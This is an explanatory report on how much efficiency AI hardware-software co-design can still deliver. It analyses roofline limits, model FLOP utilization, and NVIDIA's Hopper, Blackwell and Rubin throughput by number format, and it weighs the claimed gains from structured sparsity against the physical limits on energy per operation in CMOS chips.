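# How much more efficiency hardware-software co-design can deliver for AI

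## What co-design is and how its gains are measured

Hardware-software co-design is the practice of designing chips, number formats, system software and neural networks together, so that each takes advantage of the others. In the older approach, engineers build a general-purpose processor and researchers later fit their networks to it. *Energy Efficient Software Hardware CoDesign for Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts co-design with that approach, defining it as the joint development of algorithms and hardware toward whole-system goals such as energy use, speed and accuracy. AI companies have used co-design for over a decade. How much more efficiency they can gain from it matters to people who forecast AI's growth or write laws about AI.

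Much of the work happens before the chip exists. *Coco* (Kushnir, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's chip architects work. The architects can observe a proposed chip only through simulation and analytical models, and they test it against neural networks that keep changing. Google commits billions of dollars years before the chip enters a data center.

### What an AI accelerator does

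An AI accelerator is a processor that multiplies matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) very fast. These multiplications make up most of a neural network's computation. A layer of a language model takes a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) and multiplies it by a large table of learned numbers, the weights. The best-known accelerators are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

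*How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes how a TPU multiplies matrices. The weights are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips beside the processor in the same package. The chip copies a block of weights into a small, fast memory on the processor, passes the block to the matrix unit, and writes the result back to HBM, fetching the next block in the meantime. Matrix multiplication suits this arrangement unusually well because two matrices with n rows and n columns hold n² numbers each, but multiplying them takes about n³ operations, so the chip can use each number many times once it has fetched it.

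Data moves more slowly with each step away from the matrix unit. On-chip memory delivers data about 22 times as fast as HBM. On a TPU v5p, HBM supplies about 2.5 terabytes per second, while the direct links to neighboring chips carry about 100 gigabytes per second along each axis, about 1/25 as much. The chips connected by the fastest links form a scale-up domain, and a slower scale-out network joins these domains into a cluster.

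### One example, and looser uses of the word

NVIDIA's Blackwell chips multiply four-bit numbers at four to six times the rate of numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format. However, four bits allow only 16 codes, and a network that uses four-bit numbers in every linear layer fails to train. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), also from NVIDIA, presents a training method that works despite this low precision. The method keeps a few sensitive layers in higher precision and rounds some values up or down at random so that the errors average out. Training speeds up substantially only when the chip has four-bit circuits and the software uses a method like this one.

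Crediting a gain to co-design requires knowing what stayed fixed. *Learning to Formulate* (2026) distinguishes software-only optimization, which keeps the reference chip, from hardware-only optimization, which keeps the reference software, and joint optimization, which varies both. In the strict sense, co-design accounts only for the gains that joint optimization finds beyond those of the other two.

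Companies use "co-design" more loosely. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek adapted to NVIDIA chips it had no part in designing. Google instead adapted its chips to the workload, with one for training and another for inference (Vahdat, *Our eighth generation TPUs*, 2026). NVIDIA's "extreme co-design" refers to six types of chips that together make up one rack, according to *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* (Tom's Hardware). The broad sense is the useful one for asking how much efficiency remains to be gained, but it makes it harder to tell whether a gain came from the hardware or the software.

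### Training, inference and mixture of experts

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOP per second. Training adjusts a network's weights to improve its predictions, and takes about six FLOP per weight per token. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) counts two for the forward pass, which makes the prediction, and four for the backward pass, which works out how to change each weight. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

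Inference means running the trained model, which requires only the forward pass. It has two phases, prefill and decode, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) treats as different workloads. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt in parallel. In decode, it produces its output one token at a time. For each new token, the chip reads the weights again, along with the key-value cache, a growing store of intermediate results from earlier tokens.

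A mixture of experts (MoE) is a network that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but, as Zhao and colleagues report, uses only 37 billion for each token. The system must still keep all the experts in memory and send each token to the chips that hold its experts.

### Peak throughput and the roofline

Peak throughput is the FLOP/s a chip could reach in a given number format if its arithmetic units never waited. The peak depends on the format. For a data center of 40,000 Rubin GPUs, NVIDIA lists 160 exaFLOP/s (160 × 10¹⁸) in BF16, 700 for training in eight-bit numbers and 1,400 for training in four-bit ones. Data sheets can also double the figure by assuming that the numbers contain zeros in a regular pattern, as NVIDIA's advertised BF16 figure for the H100 does. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* says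 to halve that figure.

Memory sets a second ceiling. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs per byte moved from memory:

arithmetic intensity = FLOP performed / bytes moved

A chip cannot calculate faster than its data arrive, which gives the roofline:

attainable FLOP/s = min(peak throughput, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

*Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2008) named the rule after the shape of its graph, a slope that rises to a flat roof. The slope meets the roof at the ridge point, where intensity equals peak throughput divided by bandwidth. Programs with lower intensity are memory-bound, and those with higher intensity are compute-bound. (The paper uses the term "operational intensity" because it counts traffic to main memory rather than to the cache. AI engineers now mostly say "arithmetic intensity" for both.) In one of the paper's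 examples, AMD's Opteron X4 processor had slightly more than four times the peak throughput of its predecessor but the same memory bandwidth, so the ridge point moved from 1.0 to 4.4 FLOP per byte. A program that performed one operation per byte therefore gained nothing from the extra throughput.

In a neural network, multiplying a batch of T tokens by a weight matrix of D rows and F columns takes 2TDF operations. With all numbers in BF16, at two bytes each, it moves 2(TD + DF + TF) bytes. When T is much smaller than D and F, the weights make up nearly all the traffic, so the intensity is roughly TDF/DF = T operations per byte. An H100 has a BF16 peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s and a bandwidth of 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second, which puts its ridge point near 295. It therefore needs to process about 300 tokens each time it reads the weights to run at full speed. Prefill easily reaches that number,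 but decode for a single user processes one token per read, which limits the chip to about 1/300 of its peak. Serving many users together raises T for the weight matrices, but each user has a separate key-value cache, so Patel and Singh classify attention, the step that reads this cache, as memory-bound at any batch size.

Eight-bit numbers halve the memory traffic of BF16 and so double the arithmetic intensity. If the chip also multiplies them twice as fast, its peak speed and ridge point double too, and the batch needed to reach the peak hardly changes. How To Scale Your Model gives 243 tokens on a TPU v5e, against 240 in BF16. If engineers store only the weights in eight bits and still calculate in BF16, the peak stays the same, but the batch needed to reach it falls to 120 tokens. Both approaches save a similar amount of memory.

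The same rule covers links between chips, with link bandwidth in place of memory bandwidth. Suppose two of these TPUs split a multiplication along the dimension D and then exchange partial sums over a link of 45 gigabytes per second. The chips stay busy only if D exceeds about 8,755, whatever the batch size. D is a width of the network, so the choice of width also determines whether the chips sit idle. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) builds on this dependence by expressing the roofline of a whole language model in terms of its depth, width and number of experts, along with the chip's peak compute rate and bandwidth.

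This analysis gives an upper bound on speed and assumes that data movement and arithmetic overlap perfectly. If they don't overlap at all, the two times add up, and the job takes up to twice as long.

### Model FLOP utilization

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) measures how much of the peak a real run uses. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, give the usual formula:

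MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP the model needs per token) / peak throughput

Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token, plus an attention term that grows with the length of the text. MFU differs from the "GPU utilization" that monitoring tools display, which is the share of time the chip is running any program. GPU utilization can therefore stay high while the arithmetic units wait for memory. Such waiting lowers MFU, which the roofline caps at the program's arithmetic intensity divided by the ridge point.

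The numerator includes only operations that the model requires. For a mixture of experts, *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) uses only the weights active for each token. Counting all 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-V3 instead of the active 37 billion would overstate its MFU about 18-fold. Software sometimes discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again later. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also excludes this recomputation, which keeps the chip busy without advancing the training.

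There is less agreement about the denominator. Enskat and Wiesner divide by the peak for the format in use, while *CCL-Bench 1.0* divides by the BF16 peak. If a run on the same chips moves from BF16 to a format with twice the peak and speeds up by half, its MFU falls by a quarter under the first convention and rises by half under the second. MFU figures from different laboratories are therefore hard to compare unless both state the format. MFU also leaves out some of what slows a project down. *Beam Model Technical Report* points out that the throughput a team actually gets also depends on restarts and on whether training data arrive in time.

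### Three terms that multiply

These measures fit into one identity:

useful work per dollar = peak operations per dollar × utilization × capability per operation

Multiplying peak operations per dollar by the fraction of those operations the model uses, and then by the capability gained per operation used, gives capability per dollar because the operations cancel. Peak operations per dollar is price-performance, the FLOP/s bought per dollar of chip spending, multiplied by the chip's working life. For energy, joules replace dollars. They must be the joules the machine actually draws, since a chip still consumes power while it waits for memory.

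Capability per operation is the hardest of the three terms to measure, because capability has no natural unit. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) proposes "intelligence per joule", meaning capability, insight or task performance per unit of energy. This combines capability per operation with the other two terms and doesn't specify a unit for capability. It is easier to use the ratio of the operations two designs need to reach the same test score or training loss.

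Different kinds of co-design act on different terms, and often push one up and another down.

| Design change | Peak operations per dollar or joule | Utilization | Capability per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-bit circuits with a suitable training method | Rises | Falls if arithmetic speeds up more than data shrink | Can fall through rounding errors |
| Attention with a smaller key-value cache | Unchanged | Rises in decode | Depends on the method |
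| Mixture of experts | Unchanged | Tends to fall, through routing and memory traffic | Rises |
| Faster memory or links | Falls, since they cost money and power | Rises | Unchanged |
| Separate chips for training and inference | Can rise | Can rise | Unchanged |

The best reported gains for the three terms can be multiplied only if they all come from the same system running the same workload. For example, a fourfold rise in peak throughput on an unchanged memory system may deliver nothing in decode, just as a higher peak could leave memory-bound programs no faster on the Opteron in 2008.

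### Headroom needs a baseline and a limit

Headroom is the factor by which efficiency could still rise from a given baseline to a given limit, and the number is meaningless unless both are stated. For example, NVIDIA's GB300 chip has a four-bit peak six times its BF16 peak. A laboratory that trains on it in BF16 could gain up to a factor of six in peak operations by moving to four bits, while one that already uses four bits has nothing left to gain from that change. Baselines also change over time. Kushnir and colleagues report that the projected advantage of a candidate system over its predecessor can shift by tens of percent when architects make their quarterly updates to specifications and model assumptions.

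Chen and colleagues mention physical, architectural and economic limits together, but the kinds of limit need to be distinguished. A physical limit follows from logic or the laws of nature. For example, utilization cannot exceed 100 percent, and thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. An engineering limit is the best that anyone could build with current transistors, memory and packaging on an unlimited budget, and it moves as those technologies improve. The economic limit is the point where the next improvement costs more than it saves. Chip design can reach this limit early, because a circuit that suits one kind of network takes years to reach a data center and earns nothing if researchers have abandoned that network by then.

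Estimates of headroom can differ widely depending on the limit used, as a hypothetical training run at 40 percent MFU shows. Its headroom is a factor of 2.5 against the physical limit of 100 percent. If unavoidable delays on present-day machines cap MFU at 80 percent, the engineering headroom is a factor of 2. If getting past 60 percent would cost more in programmers' time than the freed chips are worth, the headroom worth paying for is a factor of 1.5.

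## Where the past gains came from

Between 2012 and 2023, the peak inference speed of NVIDIA's fastest data-center GPU rose about 1,000-fold. Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, attributed this gain to four factors in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). He extended the account to the Blackwell generation in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), with a gain of about 5,000-fold over twelve years.

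| Source of the gain | Kepler to Hopper, ten years | Kepler to Blackwell, twelve years |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Die size | – | 2 |
| Product of the factors | 1,000 | 4,800 |
| Ratio of the speeds Dally plots | 1,015 | 5,076 |

A thousandfold gain in ten years means a doubling every year, while Moore's law describes a doubling about every two years. The faster trend is called "Huang's law", after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. IEEE Spectrum was the first to use the name and a Wall Street Journal column popularized it, according to Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on NVIDIA's blog.

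### The five factors

NVIDIA designed the Kepler chip of 2012 for graphics and scientific computing, so neural networks on it used 32-bit numbers. Narrower numbers need much smaller circuits. A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so the energy it uses grows roughly with the square of the width. Dally therefore credits the moves from 32 to 16 bits and from 16 to 8 with a factor of four each. In his slides, he counts the step to four bits as a factor of two, for a total of 32. In a talk in Singapore (Dally, 2026, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*), he called the same step "almost 4x", which would make the total nearly 64, though he still gave it as 32.

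Complex instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. On the 45-nanometer process that Dally uses for comparison, a GPU spends about 30 picojoules fetching and decoding one instruction and its inputs. A single 16-bit multiply-and-add, which counts as two operations, needs only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead uses 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. In 2017 NVIDIA's Volta chip introduced an instruction that multiplies two four-by-four matrices and adds the result to a third. Its 128 operations use 110 picojoules, plus the same 30 picojoules of overhead. Energy per operation therefore falls from about 15.8 picojoules to 1.1, a factor of 14, which is close to Dally's 12.5. NVIDIA calls the circuits that carry out these instructions tensor cores. Dally puts the overhead on current GPUs at about 11 percent, so removing the rest would save little.

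Manufacturing process improvements contributed far less than the sevenfold drop in the process labels, from "28 nanometers" to "4 nanometers". Dally finds that they improved performance per watt only threefold. He points out that the spacing of the metal wires, which he considers the dimension that matters, shrank by slightly less than a factor of three.

NVIDIA's chips since the Ampere generation can skip multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a regular pattern. Data sheets claim a twofold gain from this sparsity, and Dally counts the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them.

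The last factor is more silicon. Blackwell joins two dies, each as large as the manufacturing equipment can print, and NVIDIA counts the pair as one GPU. In Singapore, Dally said NVIDIA "kind of cheated a little bit" with this step.

### What the 5,000-fold figure counts

The vertical axis of Dally's chart is labeled "Int 8 TOPS", or trillions of operations per second on eight-bit integers, but each point uses whichever format was fastest on that chip: 32-bit for Kepler, 16-bit for Volta, eight-bit for Hopper and four-bit for Blackwell. The Hopper and Blackwell figures also assume sparsity. If the chart showed only eight-bit integer performance, Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, would rank slightly below a chip from the older Turing generation. NVIDIA gives 250 TOPS for Rubin, while its Turing-based Quadro RTX 8000 reached 261. NVIDIA has largely dropped support for fast integer arithmetic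 in favor of eight-bit and four-bit floating point.

Growth within a single number format is much slower. Kepler reached 3.94 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) in 32-bit arithmetic and Blackwell's ordinary 32-bit units reach 80, a 20-fold gain in twelve years. This understates NVIDIA's progress, because the company put most of its effort into tensor cores, which first appeared in Volta. Volta performed 125 TFLOP/s in 16-bit matrix arithmetic in 2017, against 2,500 for Blackwell in 2024 and 4,000 for Rubin in 2026, all without sparsity. This is a 32-fold gain in nine years, or a doubling about every 22 months, so Huang's law holds only if the number format keeps changing.

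The share of the gain credited to number formats also depends on how it is counted. Blackwell's tensor cores reach 1,250 TFLOP/s in TF32, a shortened 32-bit format, and 10,000 in FP4. That is a factor of 8 on the same chip, while Dally credits formats with 32. Sparsity contributes another factor of 2. The rest of the gain, from Kepler's 3.94 TFLOP/s to 1,250, is a factor of 317, yet Dally's figures for instructions, process and die size multiply to only 75. Much of the mismatch arises because TF32 keeps the range of a 32-bit number but multiplies with the precision of a 16-bit one. Part of the 317 therefore also comes from narrower numbers, which makes 8 a lower bound on the contribution of formats.

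The list leaves out extra power. Dally puts the gain in energy efficiency at about 1,250-fold, which implies that a GPU's power consumption rose about fourfold while its speed rose 5,000-fold. Doubling the number of dies would explain a factor of two, so each die must also draw about twice as much power as before. The speed gained from that extra power per die is presumably counted in one of the listed factors.

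Sparsity is the easiest factor to doubt, since a network gains from it only if its weights or intermediate results can fit the required pattern of zeros without losing accuracy. Operators have to switch it on in Rubin. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that most models need no changes or fine-tuning to use it, but NVIDIA ran the accuracy tests behind this claim itself. Without sparsity, the twelve-year gain falls to about 2,500 times, and counting one die instead of two lowers it further to about 1,270 times.

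Comparing peak throughput leaves out gains from software. Dally also reports results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark suite, in which software improvements alone made NVIDIA's A100 up to 2.5 times as fast at training over about two and a half years. Its successor, the H100, reached up to 6.7 times the A100's first result. If both maxima come from the same test, the new chip itself contributed a factor of about 2.7, slightly less than the 3.2-fold rise in peak throughput on Dally's chart.

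### Peak throughput by format

Comparing chip generations fairly requires dense figures, which count only the operations a chip actually performs. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak tensor-core rates with sparsity, so the table below halves them. NVIDIA's GB200 page gives combined figures for two Blackwell GPUs, and its tensor-core figures are all sparse except in FP4. The resulting dense rates per GPU match those listed by SemiAnalysis, a research firm. One PFLOP/s is 1,000 TFLOP/s.

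| Format | H100 (Hopper), PFLOP/s | GB200 (Blackwell), PFLOP/s | Rubin, PFLOP/s | Hopper to Blackwell | Blackwell to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary units | 0.067 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 1.2× | 1.6× |
| TF32 | 0.49 | 1.25 | 2 | 2.5× | 1.6× |
| BF16 | 0.99 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5× | 1.6× |
| FP8 | 1.98 | 5 | 17.5 | 2.5× | 3.5× |
| FP4 | – | 10 | 35 | – | 3.5× |

TF32, BF16 and FP8 all sped up by the same factor from Hopper to Blackwell. From Blackwell to Rubin, FP4 training throughput rises 3.5-fold, but BF16 throughput rises only 1.6-fold. A lab that still trains in BF16 therefore gets less than half the improvement NVIDIA advertises for training.

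The ratios also depend on which Blackwell product serves as the baseline. NVIDIA rates each Blackwell in its eight-GPU HGX servers at 9 PFLOP/s in FP4 and 2.25 in BF16, about 10 percent below the GB200, and so advertises a fourfold rise in FP4 training throughput for Rubin. For Blackwell Ultra, the 2025 revision that Rubin directly replaces, NVIDIA increased FP4 throughput by half, to 15 PFLOP/s, and left FP8 and BF16 unchanged. Rubin's FP4 peak is only 2.3 times that of Blackwell Ultra.

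Inference figures are more confusing. NVIDIA's headline number for Rubin is 50 PFLOP/s in FP4, which its product pages now label as sparse. In its technical post on the Rubin platform, however, NVIDIA described the 50 as "Transformer Engine compute" and listed it beside a dense 10 for Blackwell. Tom's Hardware reported a fivefold gain in January 2026, and SiliconANGLE (2026) printed the same two numbers, but neither noted that the Rubin figure was sparse and the Blackwell figure dense. Lockwood, who keeps public technical notes on data-center GPUs, had to assume that Rubin's inference figure was sparse. A later Tom's Hardware article, *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*, labels it "with sparsity".

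Rubin's peak FP4 throughput is 3.5 times Blackwell's for dense arithmetic (35 versus 10) and 2.5 times for sparse (50 versus 20). The fivefold figure compares Rubin's sparse peak with Blackwell's dense peak. NVIDIA discloses in a footnote that its chart of a tenfold rise in inference throughput for the HGX servers makes the same mixed comparison. Sparsity raises Rubin's FP4 peak by a factor of only 1.4, whereas it used to double the peak.

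### Format, silicon and circuits

Transistor counts help separate the gains from better design from the gains from more hardware. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, according to University of Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*. NVIDIA gives 208 billion for Blackwell, 2.6 times the H100's count, and 336 billion for Rubin, 1.6 times Blackwell's. Dividing each rise in dense throughput by the gain from a narrower format and by the increase in transistors gives a figure that reflects how much more arithmetic the chip gets from each transistor.

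| Step | Rise in dense peak | Narrower format | More transistors | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper BF16 to Blackwell BF16 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Hopper FP8 to Blackwell FP4 | 5.1 | 2 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Blackwell BF16 to Rubin BF16 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Blackwell FP4 to Rubin FP4 | 3.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

In BF16, all three generations deliver about 12 TFLOP/s per billion transistors, despite two rounds of redesign. Tirumala and Wong (2024), in a presentation of Blackwell for NVIDIA, report that each of its processing blocks performs twice as many 16-bit or eight-bit multiply-add operations per clock cycle as one of Hopper's. The chip also has more blocks and a faster clock. But the wider blocks required a proportionate amount of extra silicon, most of it from the second die. A second die raises peak throughput per chip but does little for peak throughput per dollar, since the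 buyer pays for that silicon too.

Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell. Both consist of two dies of the maximum printable size, so the increase must come almost entirely from denser manufacturing. Smaller transistors evidently still matter, even though Dally attributes only a minor part of past gains to them.

The remaining factor of 2.2 for FP4 on Rubin is the only clear gain in arithmetic per transistor in these two steps. Tom's Hardware attributes it to tensor cores that process twice as much of the matrices' shared dimension in each pass. Rubin also has 224 processing blocks, compared with the 160 NVIDIA gives for Blackwell Ultra. FP8 throughput rose by a factor of 3.5 from Blackwell Ultra to Rubin. Together these two changes account for a factor of 2.8, and a faster clock may account for the rest.

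Some of the 2.2 may also come from giving other uses less silicon. Rubin's eight-bit integer rate is one-twentieth of Blackwell's, and its basic 64-bit rate, which matters to scientists who run simulations, is slightly lower than Hopper's. Published specifications don't include the area each format occupies, so nobody outside NVIDIA can say how much of the remainder comes from better circuitry and how much from accelerating a narrower set of formats. Either way, the gain counts as co-design here, because NVIDIA could favor FP8 and FP4 once researchers had learned to run and train networks in them.

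From the H100 to the HGX version of Blackwell, dense BF16 throughput rose by a factor of 2.3 per GPU but only 1.6 per watt. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Fully-Enabled Blackwell B200 GPUs Consume Up To 1200W* puts the HGX version of Blackwell at about 1,000. For Rubin, only whole servers can be compared. Dally gives 11.3 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, and the reseller page Scan's *NVIDIA DGX Rubin NVL8* gives about 24 kilowatts for one with eight Rubins. On those figures, peak throughput per kilowatt rose only 1.9-fold in BF16 over two generations, and 4.2-fold in FP8. A laboratory that moved from BF16 on the older server to FP4 on the newer one would get nearly 17 times the peak throughput per kilowatt, provided its networks still train properly in four bits.

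## Arithmetic circuits and the physical limit on energy per operation

Ordinary processors spend even more energy than GPUs on fetching and decoding instructions. Dally gives 250 picojoules for one instruction on an ARM core that reorders instructions for speed, while adding two 16-bit numbers takes only 0.032 picojoules. On its GPUs, NVIDIA made each new type of instruction do more arithmetic, which spread the 30 picojoules of overhead over more operations.

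| Instruction | Arithmetic, pJ | Overhead, pJ | Overhead as share of total | Largest gain still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 | 30 | 95% | 21× |
| Four-element dot product | 6 | 30 | 83% | 6× |
| 16-bit matrix instruction | 110 | 30 | 21% | 1.27× |
| Eight-bit integer matrix instruction | 160 | 30 | 16% | 1.19× |

The energy figures come from Dally and are for a 45-nanometer process. His slides list the overhead as 2,000, 500, 22 and 16 percent, but the first two are percentages of the arithmetic energy, while the last two appear to be percentages of the total.

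NVIDIA cannot repeat this gain. If overhead takes a share s of the energy, removing all of it improves efficiency by a factor of 1/(1 − s). That factor was 21 for the single multiply-add, but it is 1.12 for current GPUs, where Dally puts the overhead at 11 percent. A competitor's chip that used no instructions would therefore gain only about 12 percent in efficiency over a current GPU by avoiding this overhead.

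### Structured sparsity

NVIDIA's chips can skip zeros that follow a regular pattern, called structured sparsity, in which two of every four consecutive weights are zero. The chip stores the other two, each with a two-bit index of its position, and uses the indices to select the matching inputs. Each cycle therefore covers twice as many weights, which explains the twofold gain on the data sheets. AMD and Meta also build chips that support the pattern.

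Measured speedups are smaller. In *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, Qin (2026) timed the linear layers of language models with eight billion weights on three NVIDIA GPUs. Adding sparsity to the lowest-precision format that each GPU supports made these layers 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast. On an H100 running a complete model in FP8, sparsity raised prefill throughput by 27 percent and decode throughput by 16 percent with 64 users at once.

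Sparsity looks worse when compared with narrower number formats. FP8 and sparse 16-bit arithmetic both nominally run at twice the ordinary 16-bit rate, but Qin found that dense FP8 was faster on all three GPUs and had between a fifth and a sixteenth of the error. Each extra bit halves rounding error, but extra bits cannot restore what sparsity deletes. Removing the two smallest of every four values loses about 13 percent of the sum of squares if the values follow a normal distribution. Sparsity therefore makes sense only once a laboratory has moved to the narrowest format its chips support.

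Even then, the network needs retraining. In Qin's tests, an FP8 model solved 55 percent of a set of school mathematics problems before pruning and 3 percent after. A version that other researchers had retrained on 13 billion tokens recovered fully. Blackwell's four-bit sparsity is harder to use because the zeros must come in adjacent pairs. After retraining on one billion tokens, Qin's model with this pattern solved 13 percent of the problems, against 46 percent for the dense four-bit model. A longer run might close the gap, but Qin did not test one.

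Larger models also lose accuracy. In *SpenseGPT*, Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari (2026) pruned Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, without retraining it. With the best existing method, its average score on four benchmarks fell from 71.7 to 60.3. Leaving half the weights in the pruned layers dense raised the score to 70.8. They report that their partly dense format speeds up decode on Blackwell by up to 1.2 times.

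Sparsity can speed up training too, at least in small models. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues, 2026) matched the quality of ordinary training on models with one billion and seven billion weights by following sparse training steps with dense ones. It estimates that whole training runs would be about 1.4 times faster. However, the estimate is derived from timings of individual multiplications, and much of the speedup comes from a second, more aggressive sparsity pattern in the intermediate results.

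Red Hat (2024) released fast sparse FP8 code for vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models. Qin reports that vLLM's maintainers removed support for the sparsity pattern in 2026 because few users relied on it. Companies that serve closed models with their own software may make different choices. NVIDIA claims that most models can use sparsity on Rubin without retraining. If independent tests confirm this, it would be a clear break with these results. Until then, a factor of 1.2 to 1.3 is a more realistic estimate of the gain in inference than the advertised 2.

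Dally (2022), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, suggested keeping only 10 or 25 percent of a network's weights, but said that getting a real energy gain from sparsity is "surprisingly difficult" because handling irregular data can easily use more energy than skipping the arithmetic saves. He described the system-level gains of two earlier research chips built for sparse networks as marginal.

### A model of the limit for CMOS chips

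Nearly all present-day processors use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) transistors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how many four-bit operations such a chip could ever perform per joule. They add the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × W × V²

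Here Q is the heat released when one transistor switches, and N is the number of transistors that switch per operation. W is the number of wires charged, L is their average length, C is their capacitance per meter (the charge each meter stores per volt), and V is the supply voltage.

The estimate for Q starts from Landauer's principle that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A transistor that held its state with so little energy would often flip at random, so reliable operation needs ten to a hundred times as much. Ho and colleagues use a range of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules.

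They estimate that N is between 30 and 3,000. The minimum is based on a minimal four-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, roughly a tenth of which switch in a typical operation. The maximum allows for control logic and busier circuits. Real chips have a lot of this extra circuitry. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is still about ten times the 4,800 that the multiplier itself should need.

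Ho and colleagues assume that each switching transistor charges one wire, so W has the same range as N. The current values of the other three quantities show how much room for improvement each one offers.

| Quantity | Today | Range at the limit | Energy saved at the middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per meter | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3× |
| Average wire length | 240 nanometers | 12.5 to 190 | 5× |
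| Supply voltage | 0.7 volts | 0.1 to 0.6 | 8× |

The ranges allow anywhere from about 2 × 10¹³ to 10¹⁹ operations per joule for the wires alone, and from 3 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁸ for the transistors. (The paper's summary table puts the upper value for wires at 1.3 × 10¹⁸, a tenth of what its inputs multiply to.)

Transistors also leak current while switched off. If the H100's 80 billion transistors leaked as much as an older type, they would waste 520 watts. With modern fin-shaped transistors, the total is about 0.01 watts, so Ho and colleagues omit leakage from the model.

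Ho and colleagues combine the two terms by repeatedly drawing random values from the ranges, on a logarithmic scale, and adding the energies. The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. A multiplier's work grows with the square of the number of bits, so they divide by 16 to get 2.9 × 10¹⁴ for 16-bit operations. That is about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². In a summary for the research institute Epoch AI, they put the remaining room for improvement at 50-fold to 1,000-fold, with an even chance that progress stops before about 200-fold.

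Co-design can close only part of this gap. The three savings in the table multiply to about 130, but they depend mainly on manufacturing, although designers can also lower the voltage by accepting slower circuits. Co-design most directly changes the number of transistors and wires that each operation uses. Manufacturing is also unlikely to deliver its share soon. The chip industry's 2022 roadmap, which Ho and colleagues use for their pessimistic values, projects that by 2037 capacitance will not have fallen, the supply voltage will be 0.6 volts, and transistor spacing will have shrunk from 48 to 38 nanometers. Together these changes would cut the energy needed to charge a wire by a factor of only 1.7.

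### The gap for current chips

The same calculation works for newer chips, using their dense peak throughput and rated power. The power figure for Rubin again covers a whole server, including other processors and network hardware, which makes the gap look larger.

| Chip and power | Format | Operations per joule | Estimated limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 700 W | BF16 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 207× |
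| Blackwell (HGX), 1,000 W | BF16 | 2.25 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 130× |
| Blackwell (HGX), 1,000 W | FP8 | 4.5 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 260× |
| Blackwell (HGX), 1,000 W | FP4 | 9 × 10¹² | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 520× |
| Rubin, 3,000 W (one-eighth of a server) | FP4 | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 400× |

In BF16, Blackwell has used up more than a third of the H100's remaining room for improvement. Its gap to the limit is four times as wide in FP4 as in BF16, because the estimated limit rises 16-fold between the two formats while the chip's throughput rises only fourfold. If energy at the limit fell in proportion to the number of bits, as it does on Blackwell, the gap would be about 520-fold in every format. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on how energy scales with precision. The limit itself is also uncertain by a factor of five, which alone gives Blackwell's FP4 gap a range from about 100-fold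 to 2,600-fold.

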